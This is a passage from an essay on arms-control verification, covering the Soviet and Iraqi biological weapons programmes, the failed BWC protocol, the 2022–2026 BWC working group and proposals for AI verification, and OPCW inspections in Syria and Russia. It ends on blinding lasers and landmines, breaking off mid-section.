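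The ban did make the Soviet programme harder to run and to use. Because the Soviet Union denied having biological weapons, it gave up whatever deterrent value they might have had. Extreme secrecy kept most military planners from knowing about the weapons, which may be one reason the delivery systems were poor. These problems did not stop the programme, and the secrecy also harmed people in Sverdlovsk, where the authorities gave families a false explanation for their relatives' deaths.

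The treaty also gave critics a standard by which to judge the Soviet programme. Without it, Pasechnik would have revealed a secret programme that was as legal as the chemical arsenals both superpowers openly kept, and the American and British ambassadors would have had little to protest. The standard was less useful to people inside the programme. Former Biopreparat scientists said nobody had told them about the convention, and when it came into force *Pravda* reported this without printing the articles that contained the ban. It is unclear how much the treaty influenced Pasechnik's or Alibek's decision to leave. It mattered more to the officials who received their information, and to Yeltsin, who could present the end of the programme as Russia keeping a promise.

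The Kremlin papers contain one sign that the prospect of outside scrutiny could change Soviet behaviour. In November 1986 the Politburo was discussing whether to destroy the biological stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme. Negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty that officials expected to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. The Politburo set a timetable of about eighteen months, but the Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat kept obtaining extensions. Destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, around the time Pasechnik defected.

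## Would inspections have worked? Iraq, Russia and the failed protocol

Soviet leaders in the 1980s worried about foreign inspectors, but that does not prove inspectors would have found anything. Iraq offers the best test because it is the only country where an international body has searched for a hidden biological weapons programme and then stayed to watch for a new one.

Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but had not ratified it. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Sanctions, including an oil embargo, would stay in place until Iraq complied.

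### Four years of denial in Iraq

UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site in Iraq without notice, and Iraqi officials had no right to refuse. They could take documents and samples, question staff, install cameras and fly over the country. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), who had served as an inspector in Iraq, called this the most intrusive international inspection system ever put into practice. Even with these powers, UNSCOM needed more than four years to make Iraq admit that it had run a biological weapons programme.

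Iraq said that ten people had done defensive research from 1985 to 1990. The inspectors noticed that there were senior officials and technicians but hardly any middle managers, and they eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. They also had doubts about Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that supposedly made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide, because its dryer could produce particles too fine to settle on crops. Yet a team that had full access to the plant in 1994 reported that it was unsuitable for making weapons, which infuriated some of the team's own members, according to CBW Events. Iraq had built Al Hakam to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin.

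Trade records did more to discredit Iraq's account. Bacteria grow on nutrient mixtures called growth media, which hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kg of them, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the order would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturers guaranteed the product for only four or five. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a digest of the inspectors' reports by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the media came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals need packages of a kilogram or less. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake.

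The inspectors needed help from the sellers' governments to prove this. They wrote to several in December 1994, and Israel reportedly supplied papers on the sale of ten tons, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a German inspector whose account appears in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, puts Iraq's total imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes. Her team found 22 tonnes unopened or unused at Iraqi sites. Iraq's only explanation for the other 20 was that hospitals had used them.

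UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its findings in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. Iraq then changed its account in stages, which the inspectors described in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

| Date | What Iraq admitted | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 1995 | Defensive research by ten people | UNSCOM had presented its evidence |
| 1 July 1995 | An offensive programme that made two agents in quantity, but no weapons | UNSCOM had said the missile and chemical work was largely done, which raised hopes of an end to sanctions |
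| 17 August 1995 | 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents | The former head of the weapons programmes had fled |

Evidence was only one reason for Iraq's July admission. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had told UNSCOM that his government would address the biological question if it saw a prospect of rejoining the international community. Iraq was also adjusting its declarations to what it thought the inspectors already knew. Tucker called this pattern "cheat and retreat" and observed that the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments.

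General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left for Jordan on 7 August. Iraqi officials promptly blamed him for hiding the programmes from everyone, including his own government. On 20 August they directed UNSCOM's chairman to a farm that they said was Kamel's. The chairman's team found a locked chicken house full of boxes, which held more than half a million pages of documents, mostly about nuclear work.

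Iraq admitted to its germ programme five weeks before Kamel defected, though people often credit his defection with exposing it. The defection did lead to the disclosure of the bombs, the warheads and the paperwork. These were significant disclosures, and UNSCOM later divided its whole disarmament record into the periods before and after he left.

### Why the inspectors could not close the file

Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, in secret and on oral orders. This broke the ceasefire terms and left inspectors with very little to count. Iraq had also lied about destroying other weapons. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when the true number was 83, to conceal that it was building its own engines.

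In July 1998 a panel of international experts concluded that it could not verify Iraq's account of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists took the evidence from UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, to mean that parts of the programme probably survived. The inspectors left that December. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, partly because they believed it still had such weapons, but their search teams found none.

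Kraatz-Wadsack argues that the monitoring worked, since nobody has found evidence of banned biological activity in Iraq between 1995 and 1998. This is a fair claim, though sanctions may also have held Iraq back. The inspectors probably helped stop Iraq from rearming, but they did not convince other governments that it had stopped. Some of Iraq's resistance to inspections also had a reason other than hiding weapons. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

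Monitoring Iraq took a lot of work, even though the country had little biotechnology. By 1998 Iraq was submitting declarations on 91 sites, and a resident team of 11 inspectors was tracking 1,335 tagged pieces of equipment. The system had to cover breweries and university laboratories because either could be used to grow bacteria.

I doubt that the same methods would have exposed the Soviet programme as quickly. Iraq bought its growth media abroad, so foreign companies had the invoices. The Soviet Union had a large microbiological industry and much less need of foreign suppliers. It was also under no sanctions that it could hope to have lifted by cooperating, and it had a veto in the Security Council. But it had to keep many more people quiet and explain the purpose of bigger plants. British and American experts gained access to some of those plants in the 1990s.

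### The Trilateral Agreement

On their first visits, in January 1991, the experts went to four Biopreparat institutes, where their hosts described the work as defensive. At Vector, a researcher told David Kelly, a British microbiologist, that the institute was working with smallpox. International agreement allowed only one Soviet laboratory, in Moscow, to hold the virus, and Vector's managers quickly denied what the researcher had said. The experts left fairly sure that they had seen an offensive programme, but they had no weapon or document to prove it.

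A Soviet team toured American sites in December 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, was on the team and later wrote that the trip convinced him the American programme had ended, although officials at home wanted a report to the contrary. His account is one man's recollection, but it supports the idea that inspections can help sceptics inside a government that is cheating.

After Yeltsin's admission, officials from Russia, Britain and the United States met in Moscow in September 1992 and issued a joint statement that became known as the Trilateral Agreement. In the statement, as published by FAS, Russia reported that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. The three governments planned to look for equipment or "excess capacity" that did not fit a site's stated purpose. Russia also agreed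 to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews, in exchange for similar visits to American and British sites.

For military sites, the governments agreed only to set up a working group to arrange reciprocal visits. Visits to civilian plants went ahead in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams toured drug company plants in the United States and Britain. The working group never settled the rules for military laboratories, and the process petered out in the mid-1990s. American and British leaders probably did not press very hard because they needed Yeltsin's help in securing the former Soviet nuclear arsenal.

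The most important sites stayed closed. CISSM (2013) lists Defence Ministry institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk (now Sergiev Posad) and Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and Western inspectors have never entered them. Without access, nobody abroad could tell which half of the military staff Russia had kept or what they were working on.

Kelly thought the process was a significant achievement because it produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991. But according to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, he also thought it had "failed dramatically" because Russia never gave a full account of the programme.

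### Declarations, VEREX and the draft protocol

The convention's other members were meanwhile trying to repair the treaty. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, including on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Nobody checks these returns, known as confidence-building measures, so a government can leave out a secret programme. For decades fewer than half of the parties filed one in a typical year, and only around half or slightly more have done so in the 2020s.

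In September 1991 the parties also asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, ranging from reading scientific publications to taking samples and installing permanent monitors. They found that no measure would be enough alone but thought some combinations could be useful. For example, a declaration gives a plant's official purpose, an inspection of its equipment shows what else it could make, and an audit can reveal whether its purchases match its output. UNSCOM used much the same combination in Iraq.

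A special conference in 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. Its mandate recognised that "effective verification could reinforce the Convention" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The talks began in January 1995, and in March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft protocol of about 200 pages.

Under Tóth's draft, states would have had to declare their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. Staff of a new international organisation would have made short visits to declared sites, choosing many of the sites at random. A state that suspected another of cheating could have requested an investigation, and an elected council would have voted on the request, with no country holding a veto.

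### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes would help. He argued that it would not catch cheats or do much to deter them. He also said it would put commercial and defence secrets at risk and might weaken Western controls on exports of biological equipment.

Iraq's record supports his argument about cheats. UNSCOM had much stronger powers than the protocol would have given inspectors, and one of its teams still cleared Al Hakam. Inspectors making a short visit under the protocol, with two weeks' notice to the site, would have had less chance of detecting a violation.

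Supporters replied that visits were meant to make cheating harder, and that they had never expected them to catch anyone in the act. A state would have to either keep weapons work out of its declared plants, and so lose the easy civilian cover that Biopreparat had, or tell a consistent story to each new group of experts, which Iraq had found difficult. Many supporters also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the visits and were now rejecting the protocol for being weak.

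On secrecy, supporters pointed out that chemical companies already accepted international inspectors. Several governments, including Britain's, had run trial visits at biological plants and found that managers could protect confidential information by limiting what visitors saw. But biology poses a special problem, because a visitor who takes a swab may leave with a company's most valuable strain.

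The defence concern was real too. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American projects. In one, officials had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to find out how easily a terrorist could do it. The plant made only harmless bacteria, and the government considered the work defensive. The Pentagon understandably did not want foreign visitors there. If American officials had found such a plant in Iran, they would probably have suspected a weapons programme.

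Mahley's worry about export controls had less basis. Iran and some other developing countries wanted to end the controls, but the draft protocol still let governments refuse a sale.

The United States was right that the protocol would have caught few determined cheats. But rejecting it also meant giving up the investigation procedure, which could have been useful even if routine visits found nothing. On the last day of the convention's review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference was suspended for a year. Negotiations on a protocol never resumed.

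### Accusations that nobody can settle

In 2005 the US State Department accused China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria of possessing or pursuing biological weapons, Arms Control Today reported. The department's April 2025 compliance report (State Department, 2025) has sections on all of these countries except Cuba and Syria. In those twenty years, no inspector working for the convention confirmed or refuted any of the charges, including those against Cuba and Syria.

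The current accusations vary in strength. American officials assess that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). Since 2021 they have stated that Russia maintains an offensive programme. They are more cautious about China, describing military research on toxins with potential weapons uses, some of it involving AI (The Washington Times, 2025). The accused governments deny violating the convention, so outsiders have to decide whom to trust, as they did over Sverdlovsk in 1980. Many remember that American agencies were right about Sverdlovsk but wrong about Iraq in 2003.

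American allegations about chemical weapons in China, by contrast, have become milder, according to Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. In 2003 the United States alleged that China had an advanced chemical weapons research programme. International inspectors have carried out more than 500 inspections there. The inspections may not be the reason the allegations softened, but they give both governments something to discuss besides secret intelligence.

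In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that these were public health laboratories that received American help with safety and disease monitoring. Russia called a meeting of the parties under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the meeting ended without an agreed finding. Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI, the only such complaint in the convention's history.

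Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Western governments had good reason to think the accusation was propaganda and that Russia would use an inquiry to prolong it. But an accepted fact-finder could have visited the laboratories and published a finding. Without one, Russia could present the vote as a cover-up. In August 2026 it was still pressing other parties to consider its proposal for declarations on military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

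### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", Responsible Statecraft reported. This was a change for a country that had opposed formal verification since 2001. American diplomats then invited other states to join the initiative, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Little seems to have followed in the convention's own talks. CBW Events' daily reports from the August 2026 session mention American questions about making verification legally binding, but not the AI system.

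AI could help with some of this work. UNSCOM's analysts identified Iraq's missing growth media by comparing its purchases with its plausible needs, and software could make such comparisons across millions of trade records, publications and satellite images. This approach would work best where there are records that the suspect state does not control.

Violations are rare, so even an accurate screening system could flag mostly legal sites. Suppose a system screens 10,000 biological facilities, of which ten are making weapons. It flags 90% of the illegal sites and only 1% of the legal ones. It would flag nine weapons sites and about 100 legal ones, so only about one in twelve flagged facilities would be making weapons. Someone would still have to visit the flagged sites, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so. A government could also reject the result because a rival had built the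 system or chosen its data.

Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, finds the idea promising but warns that hostile states could adapt the same algorithms to evade the monitoring. For instance, a state with its own copy of the system could test and revise its purchasing plans until they no longer raised an alarm.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. This put verification back on their agenda for the first time in 21 years. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 190 parties can block a decision. At the end of 2025 procedural disputes prevented it from adopting a substantive report.

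By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of a draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because the remaining passages include the hardest disputes and any agreement is provisional until delegates accept the whole document. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States was unwilling to let donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for technical cooperation. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says export controls, already disputed in 2001, are still deeply contested.

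The draft's main practical gains would be a body to advise on new science and another to organise technical cooperation. It would also create a further working group on verification, and most of the August bargaining was about which subjects that group may discuss. After four years of talks, the parties were close to agreeing on those subjects but had not agreed on inspections, mandatory declarations or a fact-finding body.

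The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report before a review conference in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and he suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an obvious choice. Using the protocol might make it easier to investigate an attack, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so inspectors would have no grounds to visit a plant like Al Hakam.

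## Chemical weapons: a ban on use, then a ban with inspectors

Governments agreed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 mainly because of gas, which had killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. They added a ban on germ warfare at Poland's suggestion. For almost seventy years the protocol was the main global restraint on chemical weapons, and nobody checked whether its parties obeyed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 banned the weapons themselves and created an inspectorate.

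Chemical weapons have therefore been under both an unverified ban and a verified one. The comparison is imperfect because the second ban also differed in scope and came just after the Cold War ended, but no other weapon allows a better comparison.

### A promise not to use gas first

The 1925 Geneva Protocol is about a page long. It bans only the use of gas and germs in war, not their possession, and it binds its parties only towards one another. It has no procedure for investigating a complaint and no penalties. Many parties, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate in kind if an enemy used these weapons against them, so in practice they had promised only not to use them first.

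| War | Had both sides joined the protocol? | Could the other side reply in kind? | Was gas used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36** | Yes | No | Yes, mainly mustard gas |
| **Japan against China, 1937–45** | No, Japan had not ratified | Barely | Yes |
| **Germany against Britain, 1939–45** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Japan against the United States, 1941–45** | No, neither had ratified | Yes | No, apart from isolated incidents |
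| **Iraq against Iran, 1980–88** | Yes | Barely | Yes, mustard gas and nerve agents |

In these wars, armies used gas against enemies who could not retaliate with it and held back against those who could, whether or not the protocol applied. Japan is the strongest example, because it used gas against China but not against the United States in the same years, and had no treaty obligation to either.

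Fear of retaliation also explains Germany's restraint better than law does. A government that murdered millions of people in gas chambers would not have spared British soldiers because it had joined the Geneva Protocol. Germany had thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun. The Allies had none, but in 1943 one of Hitler's chemical experts told him that they could probably make it too, and this mistaken advice helped deter Germany. Britain had also joined the protocol, yet it planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if German troops landed in 1940, even if Germany had not used gas first.

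Fear of retaliation only partly explains this restraint. An enemy with its own gas usually also has masks and training, which make gas less useful against it. By 1945 Japan had little means of gassing Americans, yet the United States did not use gas in the bloody battles for the Pacific islands, where some officers wanted it. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would never use gas first. The protocol did not bind the United States, but the revulsion at gas that led to the protocol probably made Roosevelt's promise easier to make and harder to break.

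When Iraq violated the ban during its war with Iran, detection was nearly certain but brought almost no penalty, so inspectors could have added very little. The UN Secretary-General sent specialists to the front, and in March 1984 they confirmed that Iranian soldiers had been attacked with mustard gas and tabun. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq until 1986. Most of its members wanted Iran to lose, or at least not to win. Iraq kept using gas, killing several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988.

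### Replacing retaliation with inspection

The protocol worked best when both sides had gas, so it was an awkward basis for disarmament. A state that destroyed its stock would lose the threat that had deterred its enemies from using gas. The American negotiators who separated biological from chemical weapons in 1971 had said that armies would want reliable assurance before they gave up gas.

Getting that assurance took another two decades. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of any site at short notice, and in 1987 the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted the principle. American officials then worried about foreign inspectors entering their secret facilities, much as they had over intermediate-range missiles. In 1991 they and several allies asked for weaker rules. The convention came into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based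 in The Hague, carries out the checks.

Like the BWC, the convention defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that suit it. But inspectors can learn much more from quantities of chemicals than of germs, because chemicals do not multiply. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight with, and a stock of that size requires a plant, storage and many munitions.

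Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare its chemical weapons and any plant that has made them since 1946. Inspectors check the stored weapons against the declaration and seal the stores. They stay at the destruction plant while the weapons are destroyed, count what goes in, and confirm that nobody can reuse what comes out.

The OPCW also checks civilian industry. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules according to the danger they pose and how much industry needs them. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use, is in the first. The third includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War but is now used to make plastics. Companies report what they make to their governments, which pass the information to the OPCW. Inspectors made about 240 routine visits a year to industrial sites before the pandemic.

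Challenge inspection was meant to cover undeclared sites. Once a party demands an inspection, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The suspected state has no right to refuse, but it may protect secrets through what the convention calls managed access, for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors see only rooms they pick at random. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting it inside the site. Coe and Vaynman's model would lead us to expect this kind of compromise.

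No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that the accusing state has to name a site, which may reveal its intelligence sources. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. The United States also weakened the procedure by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow. The procedure may still deter some states from building a secret plant, since they cannot be sure that no one will request an inspection, but after 29 years without a request the effect cannot be very large.

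### The declared stocks

On 7 July 2023, in Kentucky, the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that all the stockpiles its members had declared were now destroyed. Its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents since 1997 (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of that total and the United States nearly 28,000.

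Both countries were years late. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalled that the final deadline was in 2012 and that there was "no legal basis to extend it". After long and sometimes fierce debates, the members let the major possessors keep destroying their weapons after the deadline if they provided more information about their progress. Without inspectors, the other members would have had to guess whether the delays were an attempt to keep some weapons.

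Inspection did not cause all of this destruction. In 1985, eight years before the convention, the US Congress had ordered the Army to destroy its older chemical weapons. For the United States, the inspectors mainly provided evidence that it had done so. Nixon had no comparable way to prove that he had destroyed the germ weapons.

Declarations also revealed some stocks that governments had denied. In 1992 India told Pakistan in a joint declaration that it had no chemical weapons. Five years later, after joining the convention, it declared about a thousand tonnes of mustard gas, which it then destroyed under inspection. India could have lied again, and inspectors might well have missed it. But that would have meant making a formal false declaration, when it could instead admit the truth to a body that would help it resolve the matter with little embarrassment.

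*U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) listed four countries outside the convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The OPCW has no right to inspect any of them, and most analysts believe North Korea has a large chemical arsenal.

### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the convention only to avoid an attack. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, President Bashar al-Assad's government signed the convention that September and declared a stockpile that The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* puts at 1,300 tons. Foreign ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, during a civil war, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all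 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

That removed a large arsenal, but Assad had kept part of the programme. Inspectors soon found that the declaration did not match what they saw and sampled. Their list of unresolved issues grew to 26, and only seven had been settled by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The rest involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Syrian forces meanwhile kept using chlorine and sarin.

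Inspectors in Syria had enough legal power, because the 2013 deal gave them wider access than the convention gives them elsewhere. But they had to know where to go, they depended on Assad's officials for answers and safe passage, and the war kept them away from many places.

The penalties came slowly and partly from outside the treaty. American missiles struck a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and the United States, Britain and France bombed chemical weapons sites a year later. Reported attacks became rare after that, though Assad was also winning the war and had less need of gas. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, along with any remaining weapons. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights.

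Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The inspectors now had more than 100 suspected locations to consider, besides the 26 Assad had declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's new representative at the UN said his government had by then handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria declared another production facility and a previously unreported ingredient of nerve agents.

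In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such step in Syria since 2014. The munitions destroyed so far were empty. By then the Executive Council had restored Syria's rights, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Syrian authorities have also arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, Reuters reported in *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

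The search is far from over. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported that inspectors in early November identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Some evidence may be permanently lost. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that Israel bombed known stockpiles after Assad fell so that, in its foreign minister's words, they would not "fall into the hands of radicals". Seventy-five undeclared cylinders also disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the inspectors.

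Libya had followed much the same course on a smaller scale. Muammar Gaddafi declared a stock of mustard gas in 2004, and inspectors began to supervise its destruction. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities found several hundred shells filled with mustard gas that he had not declared.

### Russia: poisonings and gas in Ukraine

In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, two Russian agents smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of a house in the English city of Salisbury, the home of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. He and his daughter survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018 after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret while their government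 was negotiating the convention. In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the leading Russian opposition politician, nearly died from a similar agent.

No accounting system could have caught this. Russia's declared stock was about 40 million kilograms, so an error of one part in a million would leave 40 kilograms missing, and the perfume bottle held a few millilitres. The convention also allows each party to keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as testing protective equipment. Russia could have moved the poison in a coat pocket, so a challenge inspection would hardly have helped either.

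The inspectorate was more useful after the attack. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison within six weeks, which made Russia's denials less credible, although the organisation did not say who had used it. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and several imposed sanctions. This was a real penalty, but it did not stop the attack on Navalny two years later, for which Russia also denied responsibility.

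In Ukraine, the violations are much more numerous and mostly involve weaker chemicals. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from October 2025, Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 since the 2022 invasion. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons. In three reports, the OPCW found CS, a tear gas used for riot control, in samples from the front. Police may use CS, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare, which settled the argument over tear gas that had delayed American ratification of the Geneva Protocol. The reports did not identify who used the CS, and Britain has asked the OPCW to do so.

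Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. In November 2026 it was discussing a visit by OPCW experts to examine its claims, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. Evidently Russia still thinks the organisation's findings matter, although its delegate had told the Security Council five months earlier that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". In the same week of November, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, receiving only 46 votes, the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026) reported.

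### What checking changed

Inspectors did not find Syria's hidden weapons while Assad was in power, but within about a year they knew his declaration was false and could identify which parts were inconsistent. With the Soviet germ programme, Western governments argued for a decade about an outbreak in one city, and learned about the rest only from a defector. In both countries, the full extent of the cheating came out only when insiders talked or the government fell. Inspection shortened the time a cheating government could pass as honest from many years to one or two.

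Verification also made the remaining uncertainty less dangerous. In 1997 an undetected violation might have involved thousands of tonnes of nerve agent, enough to affect a war in Europe. A state that hides a few tonnes now can murder exiles or terrorise a town, but it can't supply an army for long. This reduces H, the harm of facing a secret arsenal unprepared, even if p stays low for small stocks. Inspections could not reduce H in the same way for biological weapons, because a state could regrow an arsenal from a hidden vial.

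Punishment depended much more on who the violator was. Syria lost its vote and was bombed, while Russia, which has nuclear weapons, faced expulsions and sanctions and lost elections. Russia could also use its Security Council veto to protect Syria, its ally. In November 2017 it blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. The OPCW's members bypassed the veto in June 2018 by voting to let the organisation's own staff identify the attackers in Syria. But they cannot bypass a veto on sanctions that bind every state, because only the Security Council can order those.

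## Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

After the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments banned three more kinds of weapon without creating an inspectorate for any of them: blinding lasers in 1995, anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No member is known to have secretly violated these bans on anything like the Soviet scale. But since 2025, five states near Russia have openly left at least one of them.

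### Blinding lasers

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the early 1990s some were also developing lasers that could destroy eyesight. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for export, and the US Army had begun to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could do the same. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that works by consensus, adopted a ban as Protocol IV.

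The protocol is narrow. It bans states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, but not from developing or making them. It allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily and lasers that attack optical equipment, even if they blind a soldier looking through a gunsight. It also does not cover blindness that occurs as a side effect of legitimate use, for example when a rangefinder's beam hits someone in the eye.

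With these exceptions, armies gave up almost nothing they were already using. No army had built units or tactics around blinding lasers, so no branch of the armed forces had much reason to defend them. The Pentagon renounced such weapons in September 1995 and cancelled the rifle laser the following month. A ban also served the United States' own interests, since a cheap device that blinded pilots from the ground would have hurt its air force more than most.

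Scharre and Lamberth consider the ban on blinding lasers one of the clearest successes in arms control. They argue that it held because dazzlers give armies a similar effect with less suffering, and because the negotiators defined the banned weapons by their purpose rather than by technical details that would soon be out of date. They admit that they cannot easily explain why the law should treat blinding a soldier as worse than killing him.

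More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, and there is no confirmed case of an army using a weapon built to blind. However, the line between banned and permitted uses of lasers is hard to enforce. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of shining a laser at an aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. China rejected both accusations. Even if they were true, the protocol would probably not cover these incidents, because the injuries were not permanent.

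Low military value explains much of this restraint. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and fog weaken it, and a soldier who can aim at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. But two countries saw enough value in the weapon to prepare to sell or buy it in 1995. The United States also gave up its rifle laser before any treaty required it to. The campaign and the negotiations therefore probably stopped a market from forming, and low value has kept governments from reopening the question. Nobody knows whether the ban would hold if an army found a serious use for blinding people. Several armed forces now have lasers that can burn through a drone, and the protocol does not restrict these unless they were designed to blind.

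### Landmines and the Ottawa process

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, sometimes decades after a war. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed to only modest limits on these mines, because any state could block a stronger text and the heaviest users of mines blocked it.

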